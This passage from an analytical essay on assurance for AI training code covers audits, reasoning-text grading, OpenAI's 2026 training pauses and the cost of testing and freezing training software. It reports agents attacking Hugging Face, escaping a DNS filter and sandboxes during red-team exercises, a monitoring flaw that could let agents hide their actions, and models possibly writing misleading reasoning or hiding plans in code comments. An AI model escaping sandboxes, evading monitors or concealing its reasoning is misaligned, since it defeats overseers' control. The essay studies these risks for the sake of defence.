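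Confidentiality is a harder problem for training code than for a finished model. A tester can test a model without seeing its weights, but an auditor who reads the reward pipeline learns how the company trains its products. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and the public could get a shorter report. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports them, require auditors to have enough access to check whether a safety case is valid.

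Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This could work for meeting records, but it is risky for code because the summary might leave out the one line that passes reasoning text to a grader, and the auditor would have no way of knowing. The summariser would then be another verification tool whose output nobody checks. For a narrow claim, the auditor could instead write the test, have the company run it under supervision, and take away only the result.

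The most serious objection is that good evidence about tools may give people false confidence in a model whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. Even if every row of the fragment is true and the graders never saw the reasoning text, the model could still have learned to write misleading reasoning through training on its answers alone. It could also have put part of its plan in a code comment, which a grader was allowed to read. A reader who sees five well-supported sub-claims may still conclude that the reasoning is honest.

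None of the three proposals fully answers this. Feakins and colleagues concede that formal methods will probably be hard to apply to such complex systems, and rely on a named person to accept the remaining risk. Brundage and colleagues' warning about abstraction errors also applies, since a system can be unsound even if its components are sound. OpenAI admits that it can't yet match the rigour of other industries. thezvi worries about any approach that depends on listing the risks, and doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

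A developer can reduce the danger by claiming only what the evidence supports. The fragment supports only the claim that one known way of spoiling the reasoning text did not occur in one run. A separate part of the safety case would have to argue that the reasoning is useful for monitoring, with tests of the model's behaviour as evidence. Those tests would lose some of their value if the fragment failed, but even if it succeeded, they would still have to show that the reasoning is useful.

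## OpenAI's 2026 training pause and the cost of stricter assurance

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it tightened control of the systems where it trains and tests models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety. The pause is a rare public example of how much stricter control of a training stack can delay training.

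OpenAI paused training because of security and alignment concerns, not a demand for tool qualification. In July, its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then found early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. The company doesn't mention concern that a compiler or reward function was computing the wrong numbers.

### What OpenAI stopped

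OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several overlapping pauses. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused all frontier-model inference (generating output from a model) on its research clusters in runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

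Workloads had to meet new security requirements before resuming. Code written by a model had to run in a stronger sandbox, and breaking into a single program was no longer supposed to give access to the internet. The strictest rules applied to Astra and to all cybersecurity work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for engineers to move them to hardened environments. OpenAI writes that the work "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure in dollars or working hours.

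Monitoring requires extra computing even after training resumes. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the share varies widely between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of a whole computing cluster. If the monitored inference uses half of a cluster's computing, monitoring uses about another 10%.

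OpenAI's operating costs give a very rough upper limit on the money wasted during the two-week pause. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, relays figures from investors that put revenue for the quarter to June at $6.7 billion and the operating loss at $12.3 billion. Operating costs were therefore about $19 billion, or $2.9 billion every two weeks. The pause must have wasted far less than that, because the total includes the cost of running ChatGPT and paying staff who kept working. This estimate excludes any sales OpenAI may lose because later models arrive late.

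### The second pause and the delays that followed

On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a weak filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, while ChatGPT and the public API kept running. It decided to abandon the affected run and begin a new one with more alignment measures, which presumably wasted much of the computing already done.

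The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. Before then, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and wrong settings in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the internet. Two rounds of hardening had left serious holes, which OpenAI found only by attacking its own systems.

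The stricter requirements have continued to affect OpenAI's schedule. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the delay didn't hold up new products for long.

Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted better alignment and security for its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that Anthropic was moving more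 than 100 other employees. The company had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research runs continued, which should recover some of the lost time.

Outsiders can't check much of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus also disclosed a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

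### How far the pauses measure the cost of qualification

OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its training programs, but it doesn't report collecting evidence that those programs compute the right numbers. A reward function with a reversed sign could have been moved to a hardened environment with the bug intact. Full assurance would also require evidence of correctness, so it would take more work than the pauses suggest.

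They probably also overstate it, because OpenAI was adding controls to systems already in use. It had to stop work, examine each workload and rebuild the environment under pressure. A team that plans its checks before a run can do most of the work while other training continues. Redwood Research guessed that catching faulty reward environments would take a couple of person-weeks, and TrainCheck's rules usually slowed training by less than 2%. These checks are much narrower than OpenAI's new controls, but they address the silent errors that qualification is meant to prevent.

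In aviation and carmaking, the cost of qualification depends on the tool, the use and the level required. DO-330 sets between 14 and 76 objectives, but no objective has a standard cost or duration. The cost per product also depends on how widely a company can reuse the evidence. A compiler vendor, for example, can sell the same qualification kit to many carmakers.

A frontier developer often has no other users to share the cost of assurance with. It may write its own compiler passes and kernels (short programs that carry out one operation efficiently on a particular chip), then use one combination of them for a single large run. Teams outside the biggest companies also write new training software for particular models. *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* describes prime-rl, a reinforcement learning framework that the team built for its model and ran on up to 512 GPUs. The team published prime-rl,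 so other users can help test it and find its faults. By contrast, UA.News reports that Anthropic is gradually replacing outside components with its own. This may improve security, but fewer people will be using the same code and reporting bugs.

But a single training run can produce a model that hundreds of millions of people use, so the developer can spread the cost of assurance over all of them even if it never runs the same code again.

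### What a change would require

Under aviation's rules on change control, changes affecting the approximate top-k operation in Claude's serving code might lead to these checks:

| What changes | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| Compiler version | All tests of the operation, and a review of the new version's known faults |
| Compiler setting | Tests with the new setting |
| Batch size or chip | Tests with that size or on that chip |
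| Use, such as removing a workaround | The assessment of what could go wrong, and tests of what the workaround had prevented |
| Wording of an error message | Nothing, once someone has recorded why the results can't change |

It is almost impossible to build confidence in software through use when the software changes every day. Ten thousand machines would take 12.5 days to collect the three million failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence at the lowest safety integrity level. If the team replaces the program after one day, it has only 240,000 hours. That is enough to show, at the same confidence, that the program fails no more than once in about 80,000 hours. The program could meet that limit and still fail every eight hours across ten thousand machines.

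Having engineers analyze every change also takes a lot of labor. Suppose a company makes 200 changes a day to its training stack and an engineer spends half an hour assessing each one. That takes 100 hours a day, or more than twelve engineers working full time. If software can reliably show that only 5% of the changes affect qualified parts, assessing those changes takes five hours a day.

Automated tests need computing time instead. Moonshot AI's full test of a company hosting Kimi takes 15 hours and uses about 240 GPU-hours, so running it for each of ten changes a day would keep about 100 GPUs busy. A frontier developer has enough GPUs for that, but its engineers may not want to wait 15 hours for each result. They could run a short test at every change and the full test overnight, though a fault might then stay in the development version for a day. That version would still have to pass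 the full test before anyone used it for a large run or released it to customers.

### When AI writes the training code

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and Google has given a figure of 75%. These figures don't show how much of the code a person read or how much belongs to the training stack.

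Under aviation rules, a model that writes training code is a tool that could insert an error. Qualifying the model is not feasible at present, because nobody can specify what it should do for every programming request, so the developer has to check the model's code instead. If engineers stop reading that code, the check depends mostly on the tests, and the developer needs evidence that the tests work.

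More code also means that more faults get past the same checks. The expected number that get through is n × f × m, where n is the number of changes, f is the share of changes with a fault, and m is the share of faults that the checks miss. With 100 changes a week, a fault in 1% of them, and checks that miss 10% of faults, one fault gets through every ten weeks on average. If AI triples the number of changes while f and m stay the same, one gets through about every three weeks. To return to the old rate, the checks could miss only about 3.3% of faults.

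AI can help meet that target because it makes tests easy to write. A second set of tests would be enough if it caught two thirds of the faults that the first set missed. A model can also rewrite a fast kernel as slow, simple code for comparison, or plant a hundred faults to see whether the tests catch them. Developers often skip this work because it is tedious, but they have less reason to when a model can do it in minutes. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code offers some evidence that AI can help, since Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug that human reviewers had missed.

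The second set of tests may have the same blind spots as the first. Suppose a model writes gradient accumulation code that wrongly averages the micro-batch means, returning a loss of 1.50 where the right answer is 1.10. If it makes the same mistake in the test, the test will expect 1.50 and always pass. A comparison with full-batch training would expose the mistake, because the full-batch result doesn't depend on how the model averages micro-batches.

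The developer can therefore have a person write the requirement, such as "accumulation must match full-batch training", and have a different model write the test without seeing the code. Models trained on similar data could still make the same mistake, so the planted faults remain useful. Reading one requirement and a report on which faults the tests caught also takes far less time than reading thousands of lines of generated code.

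### Partial and continuous qualification

The simplest compromise is to qualify only the parts whose failure nobody would notice. In the cases so far, these include the code that decides what a grader may read, the code that divides by tokens during gradient accumulation, the code that chooses the next token, and any detector whose clean result lets people stop looking for faults. A program that crashes when it goes wrong can do without qualification. Slotosch and colleagues similarly cut the number of tools that needed qualification from 11 to one, mainly by adding checks around them.

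This approach works best if the code that matters is in a few stable places. For this reason, OpenAI built Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, into the shared software that runs its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company's research code is too scattered and changes too often to hold critical protections.

Choosing the wrong parts is the main danger. Before October 2024, few engineers would have put gradient accumulation on a list of risky code. Monitoring software is easier to recognise as critical, but it also needs testing. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the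 two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Continuous qualification would rerun the automated tests at every change to these parts and block the change if a test failed. It suits requirements that a test can check exactly, such as that two programs produce the same input tokens. It works less well for rare faults in answer quality, which can take tens of thousands of answers to detect, and for reward design, where someone has to decide what the model should learn. A change that adds a new reward would still need human review, even if every existing test passed.

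A developer could also freeze the software before a large run, so that the evidence applies to the version that trains the model. Anthropic reportedly did something similar for security reasons in 2026, when it froze the settings of some of its reinforcement learning environments. Although freezing prevents new bugs, it also stops developers from fixing existing ones. The GPUs training BLOOM had been falling out of sync for ten days before its developers noticed, and a rule against changing the code would have made the damage worse.

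OpenAI's attack exercise turned up a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let an attacker run code on an affected system. Brotli's developers had corrected the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. A team that froze its software at the latest official release would have kept the flaw and received no security notice to update.

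A freeze therefore needs a way to make exceptions. The team could save a checkpoint, run the old and new code from it for a few steps on the same data, and compare the changes in the weights. If the new code is meant to alter only security or speed, the weight changes should agree within a tolerance for rounding. If it is meant to alter the training itself, someone has to write down the expected difference before looking at the result.

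### The argument about speed

Even people who want more safety work worry about losing time to competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for developers to slow down, but considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic likewise warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Investors add pressure too. 刘 writes that some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed by its growth in the month it announced the first pause.

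These concerns are strongest for long stoppages. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses almost half of that lead, and an 11-day pause uses 12%. A 15-hour test before a large run uses less than 1%, or none if it runs alongside other preparation that takes at least as long.

Partial qualification slows only the teams that change the parts chosen for qualification. Their changes may be important, though, and a central group that approves all of them could become a bottleneck. Automatic tests reduce that risk if they rarely raise false alarms. If a suite wrongly blocks 5% of changes and a team makes 20 a day, an engineer has to investigate about one false alarm a day, and people may soon start overriding the tests.

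How much a freeze delays a run depends on the improvements the team gives up. Suppose engineers find a way to train 5% faster when a run has 60 days left. If they leave it out, the run will finish about three days later than it could have. They might reasonably accept that delay, or test the change from a checkpoint and use it if the results match those from the unchanged code. If the freeze applies to only one run, other teams can keep changing their own code.

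Faults also take up time. BLOOM's developers spent nine days merging the copies that had diverged, and OpenAI had to abandon a frontier run after the DNS incident. A fair comparison has to include the days of trouble that a test prevents, although nobody can say how many that will be for a given test.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Requiring all developers to test critical training software would help with the competitive problem because rivals would have to do the same work. But if a test failed halfway through a large run, the company would still have to stop, or keep training with a known fault while its engineers looked for the cause.
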